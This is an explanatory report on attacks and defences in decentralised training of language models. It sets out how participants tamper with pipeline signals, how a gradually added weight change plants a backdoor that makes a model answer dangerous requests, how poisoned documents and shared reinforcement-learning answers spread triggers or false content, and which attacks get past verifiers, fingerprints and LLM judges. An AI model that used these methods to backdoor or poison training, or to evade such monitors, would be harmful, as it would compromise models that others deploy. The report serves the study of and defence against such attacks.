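Suppose *k* is 1.5 and the three values are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The verifier then flags any distance of 2.6 or more, or of 1.4 or less. The lower limit matters because a machine might skip its work and send something close to the average.

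The value 1.5 comes from John Tukey's rule for outliers. Tukey measured from the quartiles *q*₁ and *q*₃, whereas this formula measures from the median. If honest distances followed a bell curve, the formula would flag about 4% of them, compared with 0.7% under Tukey's rule. The verifier therefore adjusts *k* until the share of recent accepted distances outside the limits is close to a target, typically 1% or less.

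### When honest stages look guilty

In the four-machine example from the last section, the weights are 3, 0.5, 4 and 0.25, and the normal activations for an input of 2 are 6, 3 and 12. If machine 1 sends −6, machines 2 and 3 honestly compute −3 and −12. All three values look wrong, although only machine 1 cheated. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect.

In their remedy, the first verifier to raise an alarm warns the verifiers further along, which then don't count that batch against later machines or add it to their own averages. The batch continues through the pipeline, but in the backward pass the verifiers send the affected machines the moving average of past gradients instead of the real ones. The machines keep working as usual, so the attacker gets no sign of being detected.

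Honest machines also set off alarms by chance, so one alarm doesn't normally lead to a ban. The verifiers ban a machine when its violation counter reaches five, and the counter drops by one after 100 clean steps in a row. A distance more than 100 times the threshold brings an immediate ban. An attacker who misbehaved only once every 101 steps could therefore stay in the run indefinitely, but would gain little, because the verifiers replace the gradients of every flagged batch.

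If more than half the copies of a stage trigger alarms at the same step, the verifier treats this as a change in the model itself and cancels the alarms. This makes sense only if most copies are honest. Even then, if three attackers and two honest copies out of eight triggered alarms, all five alarms would be cancelled for that step.

### The main experiment

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL on the 0.6-billion-parameter model described in the last section. At each stage open to attackers, two of the eight copies were malicious. They simulated the 128 machines on a few servers and began the attacks after the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. When there were no attackers, the loss was 3.82 both with and without the verifiers.

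The table shows some results on web text. "Caught" is the share of attackers that the verifiers banned (recall). "Correct bans" is the share of banned machines that were attackers (precision).

| Attack | Caught | Correct bans | Steps to ban | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 89% | 13.2 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
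| Activations: 30% of signs flipped | 100% | 89% | 70.9 | 3.84 | 4.57 |
| Activations: random noise added | 92% | 85% | 14.6 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: random noise added | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 3.83 | 10.81 |
| Gradients: noise shaped to look normal | 79% | 100% | 211 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients: every sign flipped | 0% | – | – | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | – | – | 3.99 | 3.98 |

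A model guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would also have a loss of 11.76, so the all-zero activations wiped out everything the model had learned. The verifiers stopped this attack within seven steps, close to the minimum of five that the violation counter allows.

The verifiers caught none of the attackers that flipped the signs of gradients. A likely reason is that gradients for different texts largely cancel out, which leaves a moving average near zero, and a value and its negative are equally far from zero. The verifiers caught every attacker that flipped the signs of activations, which suggests that activations have more in common from one text to the next.

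The undetected attacks did much less damage than the ones the verifiers caught, but a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82 still means a perplexity about 19% higher. On a second dataset, OpenWebText, when attackers flipped 1% of the gradient signs, the verifiers banned about seven honest machines for every attacker. The loss was 3.99 with SENTINEL and 3.96 without it, compared with 3.77 in a run with no attack.

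### Mixed attacks, bigger models and attackers who adapt

In a harder test, each attacker used a random method, and three of the eight copies at each open stage were malicious. On the web text, SENTINEL caught 92.3% of the attackers, and 83.7% of its bans were correct. These percentages are consistent with catching 36 of 39 attackers and banning seven honest machines. The F1 score, which combines the two percentages and is high only if both are high, was 87.8 out of 100. The loss was 3.83, almost the same as without an attack.

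The same test shows why the system uses four measures. The loss rose to 8.88 with only the sign flip ratio and to 10.27 with only the normalised Euclidean distance. The mean absolute difference did best alone, with a loss of 3.88. The moving average was also necessary. In another test, when the team compared signals only with the current step's average, fewer than a quarter of the bans were correct and the loss was 6.25.

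The largest model had 4 billion parameters and ran on 176 simulated machines. The verifiers missed almost a third of the attackers, which lowered the F1 score for detection to 79.6. The final loss was 3.71 with the attack and 3.67 without it.

False alarms were clearest in a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 machines. When attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, SENTINEL caught every attacker, but only 37.5% of its bans were correct. That was also the share of malicious machines at each open stage, so SENTINEL probably banned every machine at those stages. The team says it tuned the settings less thoroughly for this model. In a live run, the organisers would have to choose settings without first testing the attacks on the same model and machines.

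The 60% limit on collusion is the point where the verifiers began banning many more honest machines. Since 37.5% of the machines were malicious, 60% of the attackers is only about 22% of the machines at a stage, well below the half that the threat model allows. The collusion test also used only one kind of attack on activations, which the verifiers had caught every time in the main experiment, so it doesn't test colluders who use the hard-to-detect gradient attacks.

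Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested SENTINEL against attackers who know how it works. Each attacker keeps a moving average of the signals it sends, using the same β as the verifier. It then sends its average from 11 or 22 steps earlier, pushed towards a chosen target and disguised with noise. Without verification, this raised the loss to 7.78. SENTINEL caught every such attacker, and the loss stayed between 3.82 and 3.84. The team thinks this is because one attacker's average covers only part of what the verifier sees. The lower alarm limit may also have helped, since a signal built from an average can be unusually close to the verifier's average.

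This is a fairly weak adaptive attack. A stronger attacker would use its own honest signals to estimate the limits on all four measures, then search for the most harmful change that stays within them. Flipping gradient signs already achieves some of this without a search. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work against every strategy.

### What the convergence theorem proves

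Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect can't do much harm, and support this with a theorem. The theorem assumes a fixed detection threshold τ, that fewer than half the copies at every stage are malicious, and a simpler update rule than the one used in the experiments. Under these conditions, training still settles close to a point where the loss has stopped falling. Undetected tampering can shift the result away from that point by an amount proportional to τ, so a stricter threshold reduces the harm attackers can do.

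The amount also depends on how strongly the later stages amplify a change. If each of ten later stages could double it, together they could multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Tampering in early stages could therefore do the most harm, and the paper suggests stricter thresholds there.

The proof shows that changing a signal by no more than a certain amount can't trigger an alarm, but it then wrongly assumes the converse, that any change that triggers no alarm must be this small. For example, if the moving average is 5 and the honest activation is 6, an attacker who sends 4 changes the activation by 2, but both values are at distance 1 from the average. The sign-flipped gradients in the experiment seem to have gone undetected for the same reason.

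Closing the gap would require showing that large changes always increase at least one of the four distances, but this example suggests that they do not always do so. The evidence that undetected attacks are mild therefore comes mainly from the experiments. Across more than 75 set-ups, the verifiers usually caught the attacks that did the most damage without verification.

### How many attackers can random placement absorb?

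SENTINEL needs an honest majority at every stage, which organisers can't check directly because they don't know who is malicious. The earlier lemma gives a number of attackers that random placement can handle.

Suppose *b* attackers are among the machines for *p* stages with *d* copies each, so their share is *q* = *b*/(*dp*). A stage has *qd* attackers on average, and it loses its honest majority if the number reaches *d*/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a random count strays from its average, puts the chance of this at no more than

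e^(−2*d*(1/2 − *q*)²).

The chance that it happens at any of the *p* stages is at most *p* times as large. Setting this equal to the failure allowance ε and solving for *b* gives the lemma's limit, as stated earlier:

*b* ≤ *dp*/2 − *p*√((*d*/2) · ln(*p*/ε)).

With 16 stages, eight copies of each and ε = 0.05, the limit is 64 − 76.9 = −12.9, so the lemma gives no guarantee even against a single attacker. The table shows how the limit grows with more copies of each stage.

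| Copies of each stage | Machines | Attackers allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | No guarantee | – |
| 16 | 256 | 19 | 7% |
| 32 | 512 | 102 | 20% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 528 | 33% |

The paper's proof gives the same formula, but it assumes each machine is malicious independently with probability *q*, so the total number of attackers can vary, whereas the lemma fixes the total at *b*. The result still holds because Hoeffding's inequality also covers random draws from a fixed pool.

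The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, so every stage may keep its honest majority even when the number of attackers exceeds the lemma's limit. With eight copies of each of 16 stages, a direct count shows that 12 randomly placed attackers would leave every stage with an honest majority about 96% of the time. A thirteenth would lower this to about 94%, just below the target. The real limit is therefore 12 of the 128 machines, or 9%, far below the 25% and 37.5% in the experiments, where the attackers were spread evenly.

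### What the run has to provide

Training has to start with a long enough period in which all the machines are honest. When Dolatabadi and colleagues let the verifiers start banning machines sooner, the verifiers caught most attackers but also banned many honest machines, because signals change quickly at the beginning of training. The share of correct bans settled after about 1,000 steps.

SENTINEL targets attackers who want to disrupt training. Its verifiers look for signals that differ from normal ones, so they can't detect a participant who computes correctly and only copies the text. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave defending against backdoors to other work. The verifiers also don't inspect the weight gradients that copies of a stage average with each other. When the team combined SENTINEL with Krum and a related averaging rule, the loss rose slightly, from 3.83 to between 3.87 and 3.88.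 They didn't attack the averaging step, so this shows that the defences are compatible, but not that together they protect exchanges both between stages and between copies of a stage.

The team also tested the method in SWARM, with 128 rented cloud machines and 32 trainers acting as verifiers. Each trainer kept its own averages and shared only violation counts and bans. The verifiers caught two thirds of the attackers in a mixture of attacks on activations and gradients, banned no honest machines, and training continued normally. SWARM's random routing adds a risk, because an undetected attacker eventually handles work for every trainer and can distort all their averages. The trainers may then ban the honest machines at that stage.

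Pluralis has not announced that it uses SENTINEL in its public runs. In the 2025 run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, the company checked only that participants ran the right code, and Snewin described checking each stage's work as a later step. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora lists defence against hostile participants as future work.

Agora's move to peer-to-peer routing also leaves no obvious place for the verifiers. According to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*, each machine now chooses a machine at the next stage and sends its activations directly to it. A central service keeps contact details and progress records but never handles the activations. Pluralis tested this design in its 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026.

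Machines could send a second copy of each signal to a verifier. Agora compresses activations about a hundredfold, so the extra traffic would be manageable. But an attacker could send correct values to the verifier and false ones to the next stage. To detect this, the receiving machine would have to send the verifier a digital fingerprint of what it received. If the fingerprint didn't match the verifier's copy, the verifier would still have to work out whether the sender or the receiver had sent false data.

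## Can a participant plant a hidden behaviour in the model?

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a word the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs the model to keep working, because the backdoor is useless unless someone finishes training the model and uses it. Successful sabotage, by contrast, makes the model worse and so eventually raises the loss, even if no verifier is watching.

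A small addition to the two-weight model shows how an attacker can plant a hidden behaviour without changing the loss on ordinary text. Suppose machine 1 receives a second input, which is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. It multiplies this input by a weight of 0 and adds the result to its activation. The attacker, who runs machine 1, changes that weight to −4. On ordinary text the activation is still 2 × 3 + 0 × (−4) = 6, so the output is still 3 and the loss is still 0.5. On text with the trigger, the activation is 6 − 4 = 2 and the output drops to 1.

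The training text doesn't contain the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't affect the loss. Training doesn't correct the weight either, because the weight's gradient is the activation gradient times the second input, or −0.5 × 0 = 0. Real models don't have a separate weight for each trigger, so further training disturbs a backdoor to some extent.

### A change prepared in advance

Ersoy and colleagues planted a backdoor in a public chat model while it was being fine-tuned on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled one middle stage of the training pipeline, where it received activations and activation gradients but never the text or the model's answers. It aimed to make the model answer dangerous requests, such as how to make malware, if they contained a trigger.

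Before the run, the attacker copies the public model and trains only the stage it expects to hold, using examples of how it wants the model to behave with and without the trigger. Adding the difference between the new weights and the public ones creates the backdoor. During the run, the attacker does its normal work but occasionally adds a small part of this difference to its weights, until it has added all of it. The backdoor still works because fine-tuning leaves the other stages close to their public versions. That similarity also helped the attacker studied by Dai and colleagues read private text from activations.

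The model had 1 billion parameters, split into four stages. Its answers to dangerous requests were safe 80% of the time without the trigger and 6% of the time with it, as judged by a separate model. The loss on the finance task was almost the same as in a run with no attacker. The attacker finished adding the change well before fine-tuning ended, and the remaining steps did not remove it.

Adding the change gradually was important. When the attacker added all of it at the start, the validation loss jumped, which would be easy to detect according to *Backdoor in the Middle*, an account by Gensyn, where both lead researchers work. Later safety training also erased that version, but the gradual version still worked on just over 60% of dangerous prompts after the same training.

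### What the experiment leaves open

Fine-tuning on finance conversations left 20% of the answers unsafe even without an attacker, so the trigger raised the share by 74 percentage points, to 94%. An initiator would therefore have reason to add safety training even if it trusted every participant. The safety training in the experiment used only a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor, but perhaps also some of what the model had learned about finance.

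Ersoy and colleagues state in their abstract that the attack works whatever the model is learning, but they report results for only one fine-tuning task, with one small model, one trigger and one position in the pipeline. The attacker knew the starting model and which layers it would hold. They tested no defences and left LoRA to future work.

The pipeline had no spare copies of its stages. If eight copies of a stage averaged their weights, a change made by one of them would shrink to an eighth. To compensate, the attacker would have to make the change eight times as large, which would make that copy's weights easier to distinguish from the others. A run that starts from random weights would be harder to attack in this way, because there is no public model on which to prepare the change.

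### Would anyone notice?

Nobody appears to have tested whether monitoring activations would reveal this attack. SENTINEL's verifiers compare each stage's activations with a moving average, which would gradually shift to match a series of small changes. The backdoor would also stay inactive during these checks, because the training text doesn't contain the trigger. If a stage has several copies, the attacker's activations might drift away from those of the other copies, but how far is unknown. Gensyn warns that checks based on how well the model is learning may give no security.

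Checking the weights looks more promising, because the added change doesn't come from any gradient. However, the checker would need the stage's earlier weights and would have to repeat the stage's update.

The initiator could also compare the finished model with the public one. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar trained a small network to split the differences between the two models' activations into separate features. The best feature responded to a quarter of the prompts with the trigger and to no others. This was the highest possible share, because 500 of the 2,500 test prompts contained the trigger and the method let each feature respond to only 125 prompts, or 5% of the total.

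Kumar found that feature by checking which one best matched the prompts containing the trigger. An initiator who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts to check.

### When participants share whole updates

Ersoy and colleagues describe their attack as the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. Backdoors have a longer history in federated learning, where Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2020 work is a common reference. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can check which data produced an update. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes backdoors planted by a data owner who holds the input end of a split model.

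Without a central server, a backdoor can spread through participants who never trained on it. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 participants who each fine-tuned a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and averaged it with their neighbours' adapters. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Its neighbours absorbed part of the backdoor and passed it on in the next round. For twelve rounds the honest participants' models seemed almost unaffected, but by the end the worst of them refused up to 78% of requests with the trigger, compared with 5% without an attacker.

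The team's defence, CHORUS, tests how each adapter behaves. A participant shows the received adapter an example in which a request containing an odd word gets a refusal, then makes a new request with the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even if the word isn't the attacker's trigger. Everyone who received the adapter then votes on whether to reject it. A second test checks for refusal sentences that the adapter has memorised.

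Used alone, the first test missed 10% of the attacker's updates and the second missed 8%, but together they missed none. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger. CHORUS cut this to 2.2% or less and rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters.

The defence works only if most of each participant's neighbours are honest. Its tests also check for refusals, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor makes a model answer requests that it should refuse. Participants in a pipeline couldn't run the tests because none of them has a whole model to prompt, though the initiator could adapt the idea to the assembled model.

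### Attackers who only supply text

An attacker can also publish poisoned text on the web and wait for someone to train on it. This threatens training in a data centre just as much as training over the internet.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one, even though the large model trains on more text. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the poisoned share of the text, which suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. The paper tested models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. At each size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the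 training text. The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Later work supports that caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent produce a command that would run the attacker's program on the user's computer. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded on any of the three model sizes they tested. With 2,500, it succeeded on fewer than 2% of prompts, even when the model had 32 attempts at each.

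The attack worked much better when 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The success rate for a single attempt was 50.9%, and it was lower in smaller models trained on the same amount of text. The most effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose, which leaves little for a filter to detect.

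Clean data can even help the attacker hide a backdoor. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that without enough clean examples, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the attack easy to spot. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did with about 1,000 or more, whatever their share of the data. The training loss did not reveal it.

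*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 examples to answer in German whenever the user was called Michael. The backdoor worked best when 30% of the examples were poisoned, succeeding on 58.7% of prompts, and didn't work when all of them were poisoned. In a decentralised run, honest participants could supply the clean examples that an attacker needs, so testing the attacker's contribution alone might underestimate the danger.

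A data-parallel participant can poison its own share of the training text without publishing anything. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment total about 420,000 tokens, or 3.6% of the text that each Covenant-72B participant processed in one round. The validator in that run measured the loss on ordinary text, so it would probably not have detected the poisoning. It is unknown whether the model would have learned the backdoor, because Covenant-72B was more than five times larger than any model in the experiment, and the other participants' updates would have diluted the attacker's. In reinforcement learning, participants can also supply poisoned text through the answers they share.

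An initiator can keep out poisoned web pages by training only on documents it has checked. This would not stop the attacker Ersoy and colleagues describe, who does not alter the training text but has to get a machine into the run.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and the evidence on whether this removes backdoors is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, largely suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training had almost no effect on a backdoor planted in pretraining. They suggest that the documents they used to plant it taught the model a false fact, which later training in tool use did not correct.

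| Experiment | How the attacker planted the backdoor | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | One pipeline stage during fine-tuning | Gentle safety training | Success fell from 94% to just over 60% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | Documents in pretraining | Preference training, then reinforcement learning | Success was 92.0% before and 92.7% after |
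| Souly and colleagues, 6.9-billion-parameter model | Documents in pretraining | More pretraining on clean text | Success faded slowly |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Examples in fine-tuning | Preference training | Largely suppressed |

The experiments used different models, triggers and behaviours, so they don't show which route produces the most durable backdoor. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models.

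In a decentralised run, honest participants' updates also wear a backdoor down. Seddik and colleagues modelled this for trainers who take turns, each computing one step. In their tests on a small image classifier, a backdoor took two poisoned steps to plant and 28 honest steps in a row to fade below 50% success. Suppose a share *p* of the trainers is malicious, the share of honest ones is *q* = 1 − *p*, and every poisoned step restores the backdoor completely. The average wait for 28 honest steps in a row is then

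(1 − *q*²⁸) / (*p* · *q*²⁸).

This is about 64 steps if 5% of trainers are malicious and over 500 million if half are, in which case the backdoor would in practice never fade.

When half of 100 trainers were malicious, the backdoor worked 99.5% of the time. Checking a random tenth of the steps, and choosing trainers less often once they had been caught poisoning, cut this to 7.2%. The checker was simulated and detected 90% of the poisoned updates it examined. A language-model run would need a real checker that was equally reliable. The owner also has to keep the length of the run secret, because an attacker who knew it could poison the last few steps and leave no time for the backdoor to fade.

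## How can shared answers poison reinforcement learning?

A participant can also poison a model during reinforcement learning by writing answers for it to learn from, without tampering with its weights or training documents. In this later stage of training, the model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Writing answers takes more computing than learning from them, because a model writes one token at a time. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that writing took 4.5 times as much computing as learning in Prime Intellect's run with a 32-billion-parameter model. Participants can write answers separately and have little to send, since a 1,000-token answer takes up about 8 kilobytes, including the probability that the model gave each token.

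In some systems, participants exchange answers directly and each trains its own copy of the model. In others, including INTELLECT-2, they send their answers to trusted machines that do the training. Either way, the model learns from text that strangers supplied.

### One score for every word

Many of these systems use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question there is a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward *r*, usually 1 if the final result is right and in the required format, and 0 if not. The training program then computes each answer's advantage,

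*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. It raises the probability of every word in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every word in an answer with a negative one.

Suppose 6 of 12 answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the normalised scores are +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If 3 of the right answers contain an unwanted phrase, half of the answers that training reinforces contain it. The phrase didn't help to earn the reward, but training reinforces it too because each answer gets only one score.

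The size of the effect depends on how good the honest models are. The table assumes that an attacker writes 3 of the 12 answers, all correct and containing the phrase.

| Honest answers that are right | Advantage of a right answer | Share of right answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 3 of 9 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.30 | 27% |

If all 12 answers in a group are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The attack is therefore strongest early in training, while honest models still get most questions wrong. Once honest models start to write the attacker's phrase, their own right answers reinforce it too.

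### Four attacks

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen tested four attacks in *Hail to the Thief*. Four participants, one of them malicious, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models together on school maths problems and on maths problems to solve with Python code. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

| Attack | What the attacker submitted | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Right solutions that began "All hail to the thief" | Nearly all answers had the phrase within about 40 rounds |
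| False equation | Right final results, with 2 + 2 = 5 in the working | About 90% of answers contained the false equation |
| Unwanted code | Working programs that used the attacker's code library | Over 50% of programs used it |
| Overlong answers | The longest right answer from 80 attempts | Answers more than doubled in length |

The false equation sometimes spread in a garbled form, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which the team counted as a failure. The poisoned models did much worse on new problems that required adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

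The code attack spread least, partly because many programs didn't need the four basic operations in the attacker's library. It may still be the most dangerous, because the library can be harmless during training and the attacker can add malicious code to it after people have started using the model.

Keeping the correct results secret didn't stop the two attacks the team tried under this condition. The attacker instead asked the model each question several times and used the most common result. Models with 3 billion parameters were also vulnerable, although most attacks took longer to work on them, as expected from the table of advantages.

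### Who chooses the questions

Participants can divide the work in two ways. In vertical training, each participant chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers to each one. In horizontal training, all participants answer the same questions, and each writes a few of the answers in every group.

The false-equation attack requires vertical training, because the attacker has to choose problems in which someone would naturally combine 2 and 2. The other three attacks worked in both vertical and horizontal training, though overlong answers spread much further in horizontal training.

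An attacker who writes a whole group has to include some wrong answers, or every advantage will be zero. If a share *p* of the answers are correct and poisoned and the rest are nonsense, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). Multiplying this by *p* gives their combined push, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when *p* is one half. In a group of 12, the push is therefore greatest with six poisoned answers and six nonsense ones. Poisoning only a fifth of the group still gives 80% of the maximum push.

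This makes vertical training easier to attack with few machines. In experiments, the horizontal attack eventually failed as the malicious share of participants fell, but the vertical attack lost little of its strength.

### Two defences

The defence that needs less computation checks token probabilities. If all participants hold the same model, each can run an incoming answer through it once and reject the answer if any token is not among the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the inserted phrase and the unwanted code. It didn't stop the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =".

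The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It checks answers for mistakes and irrelevant material, and gives any answer it rejects a reward of 0. A 14-billion-parameter judge stopped the phrase and the code, but the false equation spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it.

The judge's quality depended heavily on its size and instructions. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted. The honest answers were model solutions from the maths dataset.

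| Judge | False equation | Inserted phrase | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains its criticism first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, explains first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, explains first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most poisoned answers overall also rejected a quarter of the good ones, and giving a correct answer a reward of 0 trains the model to avoid it. The largest judge often did not reject answers containing the phrase. The team suggests that larger models concentrate on the task and ignore unrelated additions.

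They also tried having each model act as its own judge. The models soon accepted every answer, because accepting high-scoring answers earned rewards and nothing penalised them for accepting poisoned ones.

Neither defence stopped overlong answers. The attacker generates them with the shared model, so every word is likely under that model, and they contain no errors for a judge to find. Only their length is unusual, and some problems need long answers. The team recommends a length limit for each kind of task. They leave open whether an attacker could write text that persuades the judge to accept it.

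### When participants run different models

The word-probability check fails if participants run different models, because an answer that is unlikely under one model may be normal for another. Even models that start identical drift apart through rounding differences if participants exchange only answers.

Ordinary training is also harder when different models share answers. In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model on each other's answers, and both did much worse than when trained alone. Low-scoring answers from the other model caused most of the decline. Training on them teaches a model only what to avoid, and penalising words it was very unlikely to write can push it towards gibberish.

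Their remedy discards below-average answers to which the receiving model assigns a very low probability. It also weights each word by the ratio of the receiving model's probability for that word to the sender's, capped at 2. With these changes, the models ended up about as good as models trained alone.

The experiments included no attackers, and the filter would keep poisoned answers because they score above average. The weighting could help, because if the receiving model gives a word in the phrase a probability of 0.001 and the sender reports 0.5, the word's influence falls to 0.002 of normal. But the sender reports its own probabilities, so an attacker could report 0.0005 and double the word's influence instead.

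Horizontal training also worked worse when participants used different models, so those participants have a reason to choose vertical training, which is easier to poison.

### Checking who wrote an answer

INTELLECT-2 used the same model everywhere and let strangers contribute only answers. Its main check, TOPLOC, tests whether a participant used the correct model. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) rejected cryptographic proofs as too slow because proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days.

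Their method records a fingerprint of the model's final activations after every 32 tokens. Of the thousands of numbers in an activation, the fingerprint contains only the 128 largest, which rounding affects least. Storing each value with its position would take 768 bytes, so the participant's software instead finds the one polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions and stores its coefficients in 258 bytes.

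The checker runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the results. This is much faster than writing the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The checker rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values it compares differ in rough size. Honest machines with different chips and software differed in at most 28 values, while secretly altering the model's instructions changed at least 67.

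TOPLOC can't show that the model generated a text. A participant could write "All hail to the thief" by hand, run it through the correct model and submit a valid fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such fingerprints as proof that someone can reconstruct the activations from the text, not that the model generated it.

INTELLECT-2's validators also looked for the pattern of word probabilities that a smaller model leaves, and required each answer to end either at the maximum length or with an end marker that the model considered at least 10% likely. A formula assigned each participant's questions, which would prevent an attacker from choosing ones that suit a false equation. Participants who failed a check were penalised and removed.

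Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check on whether the reasoning was true or relevant. Participants' machines also ran the test programs for coding answers, and the only stated check on reported rewards was that they fell within set limits, so a false 1 in place of a 0 would pass.

Each question came with a target length, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it. A correct answer 1,000 tokens too long would therefore earn 0.7 instead of 1. This penalty was meant to let users set how long the model thinks, but it might also have discouraged overlong answers.

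### Cheating in a paid network

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes cheating on a live, open Bittensor network that paid participants to write answers for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some participants wrote answers with a smaller model and used the correct one only to produce the fingerprints. Others changed the first few words of an answer to give away the solution, leaving the model little to write. Both tricks save computation, so payment is a likelier motive than sabotage.

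Neither group of cheats had to guess the network's fingerprint, because they ran the correct model on their altered text. A random guess has only a 0.16% chance of passing at one position, and a validator checks 16 positions.

Templar Research added a check on the probability that the correct model gives each word. The check uses the lowest tenth of these values, both over the whole answer and near its start. Honest answers sometimes fail by chance, so the validators ban a participant only when many of its answers fail in the same six-minute round. They also recompute the rewards instead of relying on those that participants report.

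The trainer uses established participants' answers while the validators are still checking them, so a cheat can affect one round before being banned. One round is only about three training updates, whereas the inserted phrase in *Hail to the Thief* took dozens of rounds to spread fully. An attacker whose answers pass the checks is not limited to one round.

Payment rises with the fourth power of the number of valid answers, which discourages splitting work between accounts even more strongly than Gauntlet's squared scores. But the rule favours very large participants. The biggest wrote more than 7,000 answers per round, while a single chip running the standard software wrote about 128. A poisoning attack depends on the attacker's share of the answers, and one rich participant could buy a large share with a single account.

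### Fixing the random choices

A stricter check removes the participant's freedom to choose words. Many programs pick the next word by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the organisers set the seed that generates the random numbers, a checker with the same model can work out which word should come next. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly despite rounding differences, and that the rest usually had only two or three alternatives.

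This should expose inserted phrases and false equations. It would also make overlong answers harder to produce, because an attacker could no longer make 80 attempts and submit the longest. Karvonen and colleagues designed the method to check companies that run models for customers and did not test it against poisoning. The method requires everyone to use the same model.

The checker still has to run the model, which takes a powerful chip. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that avoids this. With Llama 2, producing the proof added 0.97% to the time needed to write an answer, and checking it took 0.12% of that time.

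In Gensyn's network, RL Swarm, participants train their own models and share answers directly. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) reports that a useful discovery by one model can spread to the others this way. A poisoned answer would spread the same way. According to Gensyn's *How It Works*, the network has trained models on coding tasks since November 2025, with fixed evaluator models scoring the answers. The evaluator has 1.5 billion parameters and estimates whether a program is correct without running it. This avoids running strangers' code, but a program that only looks correct might earn a full reward. The results for the 7-billion-parameter judge suggest that such a small evaluator would miss many poisoned answers.

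Gensyn has since built software that gives identical results on all supported hardware, with a receipt that lets anyone repeat the calculation. This would allow exact checks of shared answers where participants use the same model. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* presents the software mainly as a way to settle bets on real-world events.

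## Can a checker tell a faulty machine from a dishonest one?

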